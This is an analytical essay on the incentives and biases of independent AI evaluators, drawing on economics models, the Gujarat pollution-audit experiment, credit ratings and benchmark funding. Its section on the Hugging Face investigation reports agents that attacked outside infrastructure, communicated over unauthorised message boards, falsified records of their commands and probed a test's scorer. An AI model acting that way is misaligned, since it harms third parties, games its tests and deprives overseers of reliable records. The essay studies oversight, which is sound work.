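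An outsider would struggle to tell a cautious evaluator from a pessimistic one, since both may search hard, warn quickly and be reluctant to call a model safe. The difference might show over time. If repeated searches find nothing, a pessimist should move toward the regulator's view of how common danger is, but a cautious evaluator has no reason to change how it weighs missed dangers against false alarms.

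### Why employers want staff who care

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explain why workers who share their employer's mission need weaker pay incentives. In their model, a worker's effort e equals the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It earns the worker a bonus b and, if they share the employer's mission, a private satisfaction θ. The worker therefore chooses e = b + θ. The employer picks the bonus that maximises (π − b)(b + θ), which is b = (π − θ)/2 if the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

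With π = 1, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. A worker who does care, with θ = 0.4, works harder for a smaller bonus, succeeding 70% of the time with a bonus of 0.3.

Commitment to a mission is especially useful in an audit, where almost any bonus for results gives the evaluator a stake in them. Evaluators have a reason to raise false alarms if they earn a bonus for finding dangers, and to avoid looking if the bonus is for clean reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for discovering more failures. Under that rule, evaluators need another reason to work hard, and mission is an obvious candidate. But the satisfaction people get from a mission depends on how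 well the task matches what they care about. Someone who joined an evaluator to prevent catastrophes may put little effort into checking whether a chatbot works for blind users.

Canice Prendergast argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that an agency may want staff whose preferences differ from its own. It can't easily pay officials for good decisions, so it relies on how much they care, and people with strong feelings about a case investigate it more thoroughly. The agency should hire people who sympathise with its clients if the clients want roughly what society wants for them, as patients usually do, but people who are somewhat hostile if the clients want leniency whatever the facts, as suspects and tax evaders do.

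A developer that wants to release its model whatever an audit finds resembles the suspect more than the patient. By Prendergast's reasoning, a regulator should then want evaluators who are more suspicious of developers than it is, and should accept some unfairness to developers in return for more effort from evaluators. He also warns that volunteers may not have the bias the agency wants, because a job with power over clients attracts both people who want to be tough on them and people who want to let them off. Frontier evaluation could attract both people who fear the technology and people who admire the companies that build it.

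### Why an honest evaluator may soften a true warning

Even an evaluator that wants to be accurate may fail to report alarming findings if readers suspect it of being alarmist. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses this problem using an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but who the decision maker thinks might be biased towards one answer. The adviser may still hold back that answer, because they will be needed again and want the decision maker to listen next time.

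Suppose that one evaluator in ten is an alarmist who always warns, that the other nine are honest, and that the evidence is soft. Of 1,000 models, the honest evaluators audit 900 and warn about 144, while the alarmists audit 100 and warn about all of them. If a reader knows only that a report contains a warning, the chance that it came from an alarmist is 100/244, or 41%. If the report is clean, the chance is zero.

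Revealing the truth after each decision, as Morris's model does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Of the warnings that prove correct, 20 in 164 come from alarmists, so even an evaluator whose warning proves correct has a 12% chance of being an alarmist, slightly higher than before. An evaluator that calls a dangerous model safe looks mistaken, but not alarmist. An honest evaluator therefore has a reason to say "safe" when it believes the model is dangerous. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about its future influence, its first report conveys no information.

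Hard evidence largely solves this problem, because an alarmist can't produce a working attack on a safe model. Evaluators are most at risk of softening their warnings when they can't yet demonstrate what they are warning about, such as how a future model might behave.

### Loyalty to the mission and distrust of the regulator

An evaluator may also hide true findings because it doesn't trust the regulator to use them well. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) gives the example of a consumer protection agency whose staff joined to protect consumers but whose politically appointed head wants to help certain businesses. Some of the staff would risk retaliation rather than share what they know that would help the head write the rule those businesses want.

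In one formal model, an adviser holds hard evidence and wants policy to respond to it less than the leader does. The leader rewards disclosure, for example with future influence. An adviser that wants policy to respond at least half as strongly as the leader does will reveal everything. A more resistant adviser reveals evidence only if it would move policy by less than a certain amount. Such an adviser hides more if it is more competent, because the leader gives better evidence more weight and so moves policy further.

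The next table applies their formulas to an adviser that wants no change. For illustration, the true state of the world has a variance of 1, the reward for disclosure is 0.25 and the leader's loss is the square of any error. The adviser therefore reveals anything that would move policy by less than 0.5.

| Weight the leader gives the evidence | Chance that the adviser reveals it | Share of the leader's loss removed | Share removed if the adviser revealed everything |
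|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 5.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 52% | 4.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 42% | 3.4% | 80% |

The leader does best here with the least competent adviser. Compulsory disclosure doesn't reliably fix this, because a competent adviser that can't keep its results private may decide not to investigate. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that when advisers choose whether to investigate, a leader should require only the less competent ones to disclose their results.

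The result depends on the kind of disagreement. If the adviser instead wants policy shifted by a fixed amount in one direction, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, more competent advisers reveal more. Their model seems to better describe an evaluator that always wants somewhat stricter safeguards. Denisenko and colleagues' model would suit an evaluator that fears an overreaction. Such an evaluator might find that an AI model is exceptionally good at hacking and keep quiet because it expects the government to use the AI as a weapon.

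### What METR and Apollo Research say they want

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about advanced AI systems, their risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It says it wants its assessments of companies above all to be accurate and impartial. It also believes that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. Its aims favor accuracy, but these beliefs could make its staff more pessimistic than a regulator who doesn't share them.

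In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research was more open about the outcomes it hoped for. Its mission was to reduce catastrophic risks by auditing AI systems. It hoped that striking demonstrations might persuade people to propose regulation or slow AI progress, and it listed buying time for safety research as a benefit of audits. But it also expected good audits to make investment less risky and increase public trust in AI. It argued that outside auditors' incentives were closer to the public's than developers' incentives were, but conceded that "some perverse incentives" remained.

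Apollo has since acquired a commercial interest too. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026), a type of company that can pursue profit alongside a stated social purpose. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* gives the company's current goal as securing frontier AI systems and advertises Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour.

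These facts support an argument that such evaluators have a motive to find danger. Their staff chose the work because they were worried, and a frightening result shows that the worry was justified. It also makes their organisation more important and its preferred laws more likely to pass. In Apollo's case, it could also help sell its product.

The opposite argument is that these evaluators will be too reassuring because they can do nothing without access. A developer decides whether, when and on what terms to grant it, and may not grant it again to an evaluator that embarrasses the company. An evaluator that believes its work reduces the risk of catastrophe would see losing access as bad for the world. On this view, the most committed evaluators could be the easiest to influence, because they have the strongest reason to keep their access.

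Published findings are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either argument. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools improved their productivity. An organisation that wanted only to alarm people about the pace of AI would have little reason to publicise that result, yet METR includes it in an appeal for donations. METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also wrote that Anthropic's report failed to support its own conclusion, which an organisation that wanted only to please AI developers would not have done.

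Neither argument depends on the evaluator being so crude, though. Both could be right about emphasis, tone and the choice of what to study, where a reader is much less likely to notice the mission's influence.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows an evaluator under both kinds of pressure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis. The investigation produced a single 91-page joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment, but it used free OpenAI credits that it valued at roughly $400,000.

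OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. That left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its plans to fix them. METR had called for a broader inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven narrower questions, including one OpenAI added about whether ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had contributed to what they did.

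Within those limits, the investigators pushed for more evidence. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To see what was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check is a good example of visible effort because the investigators measured how much OpenAI's selection had left out instead of trusting it.

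About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and in about 7% of transcripts they made it look as if they had run a different command.

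Other conclusions were reassuring. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, and the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An evaluator that wanted to frighten people could have left out this finding.

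These reassuring findings deserve extra trust if the investigators wanted to raise the alarm, because the findings went against that interest. But if the investigators wanted to keep OpenAI's goodwill, their alarming findings deserve the extra trust. A reader who can't tell which motive was stronger doesn't know which findings to trust more.

METR has given unusually direct evidence that its need for companies' goodwill influenced its report. It explains in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive claims. It also says that after feedback from OpenAI it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity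 and tone.

The investigators in that footnote were more careful about what they wrote because they wanted more investigations of this kind to happen, which is part of their mission, and not because of money or friendship. Morris's honest adviser also shades a report to preserve influence over later decisions, although the adviser fears looking biased and METR feared jeopardizing future investigations. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the admission lets readers adjust, but they don't know by how much because they can't see the sentences that changed.

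Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was blunter on Planned Obsolescence than in the joint report. She called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and stressed that the opinion was hers alone. The joint report may have toned down what the investigators believed, but it is equally possible that they kept their opinions out of a factual report, as good investigators should.

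OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained over a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR again stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's own report on the incident for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning. The outside evaluators therefore gave the public more of the agents' verbatim reasoning than the developer did.

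The case is still a weak test of whether commitment to a mission makes an evaluator candid. The attack was already public, and OpenAI had described the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier, so nobody could have written a report that found no problems. A harder test would involve a danger that only the evaluator and the developer knew about. The public also sees only the investigations that developers permit. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized only OpenAI, for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. If developers choose evaluators they expect to be considerate, readers can learn little from a series of fair-looking reports about the evaluators who were never given access.

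One way to test whether commitment to a mission makes evaluators more informative is to give the same transcripts to evaluators with different views about AI risk and compare their conclusions. Another is to check an evaluator's predictions against later events. Either would reveal more than counting alarming and reassuring reports, because nobody knows what the right proportion is.

An evaluator's conclusion can be true even if the evaluator benefits from it. In September 2026 Apollo Research stated that testing finished models could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face one, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo would gain from such access. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release, so a test limited to models about to go on sale would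 have missed it.

### Ideological conflicts of interest

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues observed that disclosure and recusal can manage an evaluator's financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A shareholding has an owner, a size and a direction of bias, and the owner can sell it, but no register records how pessimistic an evaluator is or how much worse it considers one error than another. The evaluator may not know these things itself. Recusal is also impractical when most of the people competent to investigate loss of control entered the field because they were worried about it.

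Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions, but ask that those opinions not determine in advance which evidence an evaluator considers, how it interprets the results or what it reports. They compare evaluators to forensic scientists, whose profession had to develop safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions did not prevent it.

Shared beliefs can also draw evaluators and developers together. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators share social and professional circles with developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways. They warn of an ideological "monoculture". An evaluator from such a circle might search very hard for the catastrophes that it and the developer both fear, but hardly look for a danger that neither takes seriously. A clean report from that evaluator would be informative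 about the feared catastrophes but nearly worthless as evidence about the neglected danger.

The four writers who give this warning have commitments of their own. All belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, and two organise a project that tests AI in everyday use, the kind of evaluation they want regulators to support more. They may well be right that current plans focus too much on catastrophe, but a regulator that followed their advice would be replacing one set of priorities with another.

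One proposal is for the evaluator to write down its plan before testing begins, then separate the planned tests in its report from anything it tried later. The evaluator's beliefs could still influence its choice of tests, as a stake in the decision could, so a regulator would need to check the plan for dangers it omits.

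## What changes when the audited company chooses and pays the evaluator?

Even an evaluator committed to its mission needs money, and the developer is often the easiest source. A developer that pays for an audit can usually also choose who does it. Paying the evaluator and choosing it can each make the report less informative, in different ways.

An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays can lose future work by reporting a danger. Suppose its future contracts with the developer are worth $10 million, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will go elsewhere if it reports a danger it has found. Reporting then costs it $5 million on average. Suppose also that if it hides the danger, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. Hiding the danger is then more profitable unless exposure would cost the evaluator more than $100 million in penalties and lost clients, and a small evaluator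 doesn't have that much to lose. If outsiders rechecked enough of its work to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, a loss of more than $25 million would be enough to make reporting more profitable.

Reputation works best as a safeguard when mistakes are discovered quickly, which is unlikely when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Even a famous auditor's reputation can fail to protect readers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

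A developer's choice of evaluator can do harm even if every evaluator is honest. In the running example, a full search misses one dangerous model in five. Suppose a developer privately hires three evaluators, whose searches miss dangers independently of one another, and publishes a clean report if it gets one. A dangerous model then has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. Of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, about 98 dangerous ones and all 800 safe ones would get a clean report. The chance of danger after a published clean report is therefore 10.9%, just above the stricter regulator's limit, instead of 4.8% with a single evaluator. If the regulator saw all three reports and all were clean, the chance of danger would be 0.2%.

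### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke a firm's certificate for filing false reports. These safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many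 auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for a new audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

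To compare the two systems, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the other plants near the end of the second year. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Colleges' readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

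Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors also filed inaccurate reports on some of the cleanest plants. The colleges found more very low readings than the auditors did, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a low one. Inaccurate reports therefore reflected low effort as well as dishonesty.

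Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The plants had good reason to care what the auditors reported, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

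The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But Duflo and colleagues found that the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better firms joining, or from firms having more money to spend on all their audits.

The timing suggests that accuracy pay helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. This comparison isn't experimental, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Tentative evidence suggests that the rechecks helped too. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently remeasured one of their client plants.

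No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, the two parts of the reform that most resemble proposals for AI. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could bribe an auditor whom someone else had assigned and paid if nobody rechecked the auditor's work. If rechecks were the only change, plants would still seek out auditors known to be lenient.

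### Credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests

Bond ratings provide better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Investors once paid for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

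The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that the bonds had simply improved. But Standard & Poor's made the switch only once, and it might have changed its methods at the same time. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, since the ratings investors paid for may have been too harsh.

Later studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues support the suspicion that the prospect of business influenced ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors, and found a larger gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the differences between their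 assessments predicted later downgrades.

Competition between evaluators can make the problem worse if the client still chooses among them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in a 2011 paper that as competition increased from a third credit rating agency, Fitch, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang later disputed this, arguing that unobserved differences between industries explain the pattern. The effect of competition on ratings is therefore less certain than the effect of payment.

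Vehicle emissions tests give clearer evidence about the effect of letting the audited party choose its evaluator. Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State in a 2013 paper. Car owners can use any station. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Because prices were restricted, leniency was one of the few ways stations could compete. The study is observational, and places with many stations may differ in other ways, but if drivers shop for a pass, we would expect stations with more competitors to be more likely to lose the customers they fail.

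These results complicate the common recommendation to increase the number of frontier AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want that number to grow quickly, but they also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator. Without such terms, growth might only give developers more lenient evaluators to choose from.

### Who pays AI evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers generally funds the organisations that assess AI. METR refuses fees, Accenture accepts them, and Apollo Research also has a product to sell. Government institutes rely on public budgets. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at over 100, and said its American counterpart had far fewer resources. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees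 and Apollo 15 to 20, and that specialised safety evaluators worldwide employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

Refusing a fee removes only part of the developer's influence, because the evaluator still needs access to the next model. In the earlier calculation, access could replace the $10 million, and an evaluator that can't work without new models may value access more than the money. METR's admission about the drafting of its Hugging Face report suggests that this pressure is real. A government institute without legal power to demand access faces the same pressure.

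Koivula and Tlaie describe evaluators' ties to AI companies other than client fees. Many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are evaluating. Philanthropic funding avoids these ties, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and small to support the field. Donors may also have missions of their own.

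### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Developers also influence the public tests that journalists, customers and investors use to compare models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, whose FrontierMath score OpenAI advertised. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

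Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise or that Epoch AI scored the model generously, so their claim that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation goes too far. Someone has to pay for hard tests, and a developer that wants to measure its own progress has a legitimate reason to do so. The secrecy is harder to defend, because readers who saw the advertised score didn't know that the company had paid for the test and so had no reason to ask whether it had seen the questions.

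Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses Scale AI as its main example. Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rely on private questions and expert graders, and its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranks. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't check whether they favour a client.

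Bansal and Maini argue that such rankings could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith, because the same people might write a client's training data and later grade its model. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the experts at two data companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the two Mistral copies' replies to 805 new questions.

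| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Replacing one judge with the other shifted the result by almost 12 percentage points in favour of the model that the new judge had taught. The experiment can't show which judge was more accurate, and 2024 language models may be a poor substitute for human experts. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings at the time. Still, the experiment shows a bias that a central fund wouldn't remove, since the judges had no financial reason to favour any model.

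A developer can also exploit a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Bansal and Maini observe that people publicly discuss differences of only 5 to 20 points.

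Much of such a gain is luck. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the variant's true level on average. A developer that publishes only this score is doing the reverse of the rival who ran 20 tests and reported a single failure. Publishing every score, or retesting the top-scoring variant, would expose most of the luck. If the variants do differ in quality, testing many is a sensible way to find a good one, provided the developer releases the variant whose score it publishes.

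### A simulation of evaluator capture

Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study what might happen if an evaluator depended on the companies it ranks. The simulated market had six developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator and a news outlet, and it ran for 40 monthly rounds. They compared an ordinary leaderboard with one run as a business. Developers could pay the business for extra attempts, of which only the best counted, and for early access that gave them a partial view of how new benchmarks would score them.

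In one version of the simulation, developers, funders and the regulator followed fixed rules, while in the other, language models made their decisions. Dave and colleagues measured market concentration with an index that rises towards 1 as a single company takes over the market. The index rose by 0.041 in the rule-based version and fell by 0.029 in the language-model version.

Neither result is reliable. The rule-based version ran 30 times for each leaderboard, and its result had a p-value of about 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The language-model version ran only twice for each leaderboard. In both of those comparisons, the commercial leaderboard slightly widened the gap between developers' scores and customers' satisfaction, by 0.011 and 0.008. A wider gap is unsurprising because counting only the best of several attempts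 raises scores without improving the models.

Dave and colleagues rightly present the simulation only as a way to generate hypotheses. Their evaluator sells extra attempts and information, but it never chooses to be lenient with a good customer, so the simulation doesn't test whether the hope of future business makes an evaluator lenient.

### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. A non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators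 working with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

Having a pooled fund choose and pay evaluators would break the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competition law may be an obstacle when rivals pool their money. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the fund's choices can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though a legislature would have to impose it and someone would still have to decide who controls the money. A flat fee from a fund also gives evaluators no reason to search hard, which is why Gujarat's accuracy pay and rechecks matter. With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn how a developer's systems work.

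Brundage and colleagues also mention that businesses using AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits. These businesses would want to know whether a model is reliable enough for them. They have less reason to pay to uncover dangers to other people, and each would benefit if its competitors paid instead.

Insurers might have a stronger interest in accuracy than evaluators chosen and paid by the company they audit. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV are an encouraging precedent. According to Koivula and Tlaie, after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers.

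Boilers, however, usually explode one at a time, so an insurer can learn how often they fail and survive a bad year. Koivula and Tlaie warn that harm from AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once. They also warn that insurance will encourage good audits only if the law makes developers liable for the harm. An insurer also cares only about the damage it would have to pay for.

Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A full search finds danger in 16% of models, so it is worth $16 billion to society and $160 million to the insurer. The insurer's $160 million would still pay for a very thorough audit. But if a dangerous model had only a 1% chance of causing the damage, the search would be worth $160 million to society and $1.6 million to the insurer. The insurer would also have no particular reason to share what it learned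 with a regulator.

### Paying for detection

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a model to show how paying evaluators for each danger they find could fail. The government in the model can't tell strong auditors from weak ones. A strong auditor spends 1 unit more on tools and staff and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a weak auditor never catches one. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how carefully to work.

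Bova compares a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company with a payment of 1.2 units to every auditor, which the government takes back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The table shows what each auditor earns after costs, calculated from the model's formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty: strong auditor | Bounty: weak auditor | Withdrawable payment: strong auditor | Withdrawable payment: weak auditor |
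|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is strong | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row matters most. A strong auditor deters companies from working unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A withdrawable payment rewards the auditor for deterring unsafe work, but the second row shows why this doesn't always succeed. Once companies are used to working safely, a weak auditor keeps the payment and saves the cost of good tools.

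In the running example, a large enough reward for finding danger did produce a real search, but there one model in five remained dangerous however good the evaluator was. Bounties should therefore work better for dangers that a developer can't foresee or prevent than for those it creates by choosing to skip precautions. Like any bonus for finding danger, they also encourage false alarms when the evidence is hard to verify.

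The main weakness of Bova's alternative is that the government has to notice what the auditor missed. In the first row, the model assumes that it always does. Otherwise, a weak auditor would keep the payment whenever its misses went unnoticed. With a payment of 1.2, a strong auditor would then do better than a weak one only if the government noticed at least 83% of misses. A payment of 5 would lower that threshold to 20%. But Bova finds that much larger payments also sustain strong auditors where the risk is low, which slows companies down for little benefit.

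### A small field

In Gujarat, an audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client was rarely a disaster. An AI evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could eliminate a large part of its income or most of its access to the best models. AI evaluators may therefore have a stronger incentive to be lenient. But the field is small enough that people know each evaluator and may notice if a developer drops one after a critical report. That protection is limited while, as Brundage and colleagues report, contracts often restrict what evaluators can disclose.

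Credit rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators in one respect, because two or three of them issue most ratings. But they rate thousands of issuers, and no single issuer matters to them as much as OpenAI or Anthropic might matter to an AI evaluator. Bova's results also depend on the number of companies. The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies. Reducing the auditors to about 10 makes no difference, but reducing the companies to about 10 weakens the benefit of paying auditors.

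Random assignment would be difficult to copy for frontier AI audits because evaluators specialise. For example, Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A lottery among all evaluators would often pick one without the right skills, and a lottery among those with the right skills might have only one or two entrants. Having an outside body choose the evaluator would still stop a developer from picking a lenient one.

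How easily an audit can be rechecked depends on the kind of test. The typical recheck in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit and used the same equipment and procedures. A second evaluator could similarly rerun a fixed set of questions or attacks on an unchanged model. An open-ended search by experts is harder to recheck because it has no standard procedure to repeat, and a second search could cost as much as the first. If a second team does find a serious danger that the first missed, that is still some evidence about the first team's effort, though the second team may just have been luckier.

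## How should a regulator combine evaluators with different incentives?

A regulator with reports from several evaluators has to decide how much weight to give each report. The weight depends on what the evaluator would have said about a dangerous model and about a safe one.

### Reading reports together

Suppose a developer-friendly evaluator issues warnings for 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, while a rival of the developer issues them for 98% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. The friendly evaluator is then 20 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, while the rival is only 1.6 times as likely. If the odds of danger start at 1 to 4, the regulator can multiply them by the ratio for each report it receives.

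A warning from the friendly evaluator alone raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 83%, while a warning from the rival alone raises it only to 29%. Reassurance from the rival lowers the probability from 20% to 1.2%, while reassurance from the friendly evaluator lowers it only to 13%. The table shows the results when both evaluators report on 1,000 models.

| Friendly evaluator | Rival | Models | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger |
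|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Warns | 88 | 78 | 89% |
| Reassures | Warns | 588 | 118 | 20% |
| Reassures | Reassures | 316 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Warns | Reassures | 8 | 2 | 20% |

In 588 cases, each evaluator reports the result that favors its own interests, so the two reports conflict and cancel out, and the regulator learns nothing. With other numbers, the reports might not cancel exactly. When the evaluators agree, the regulator has a nearly certain answer.

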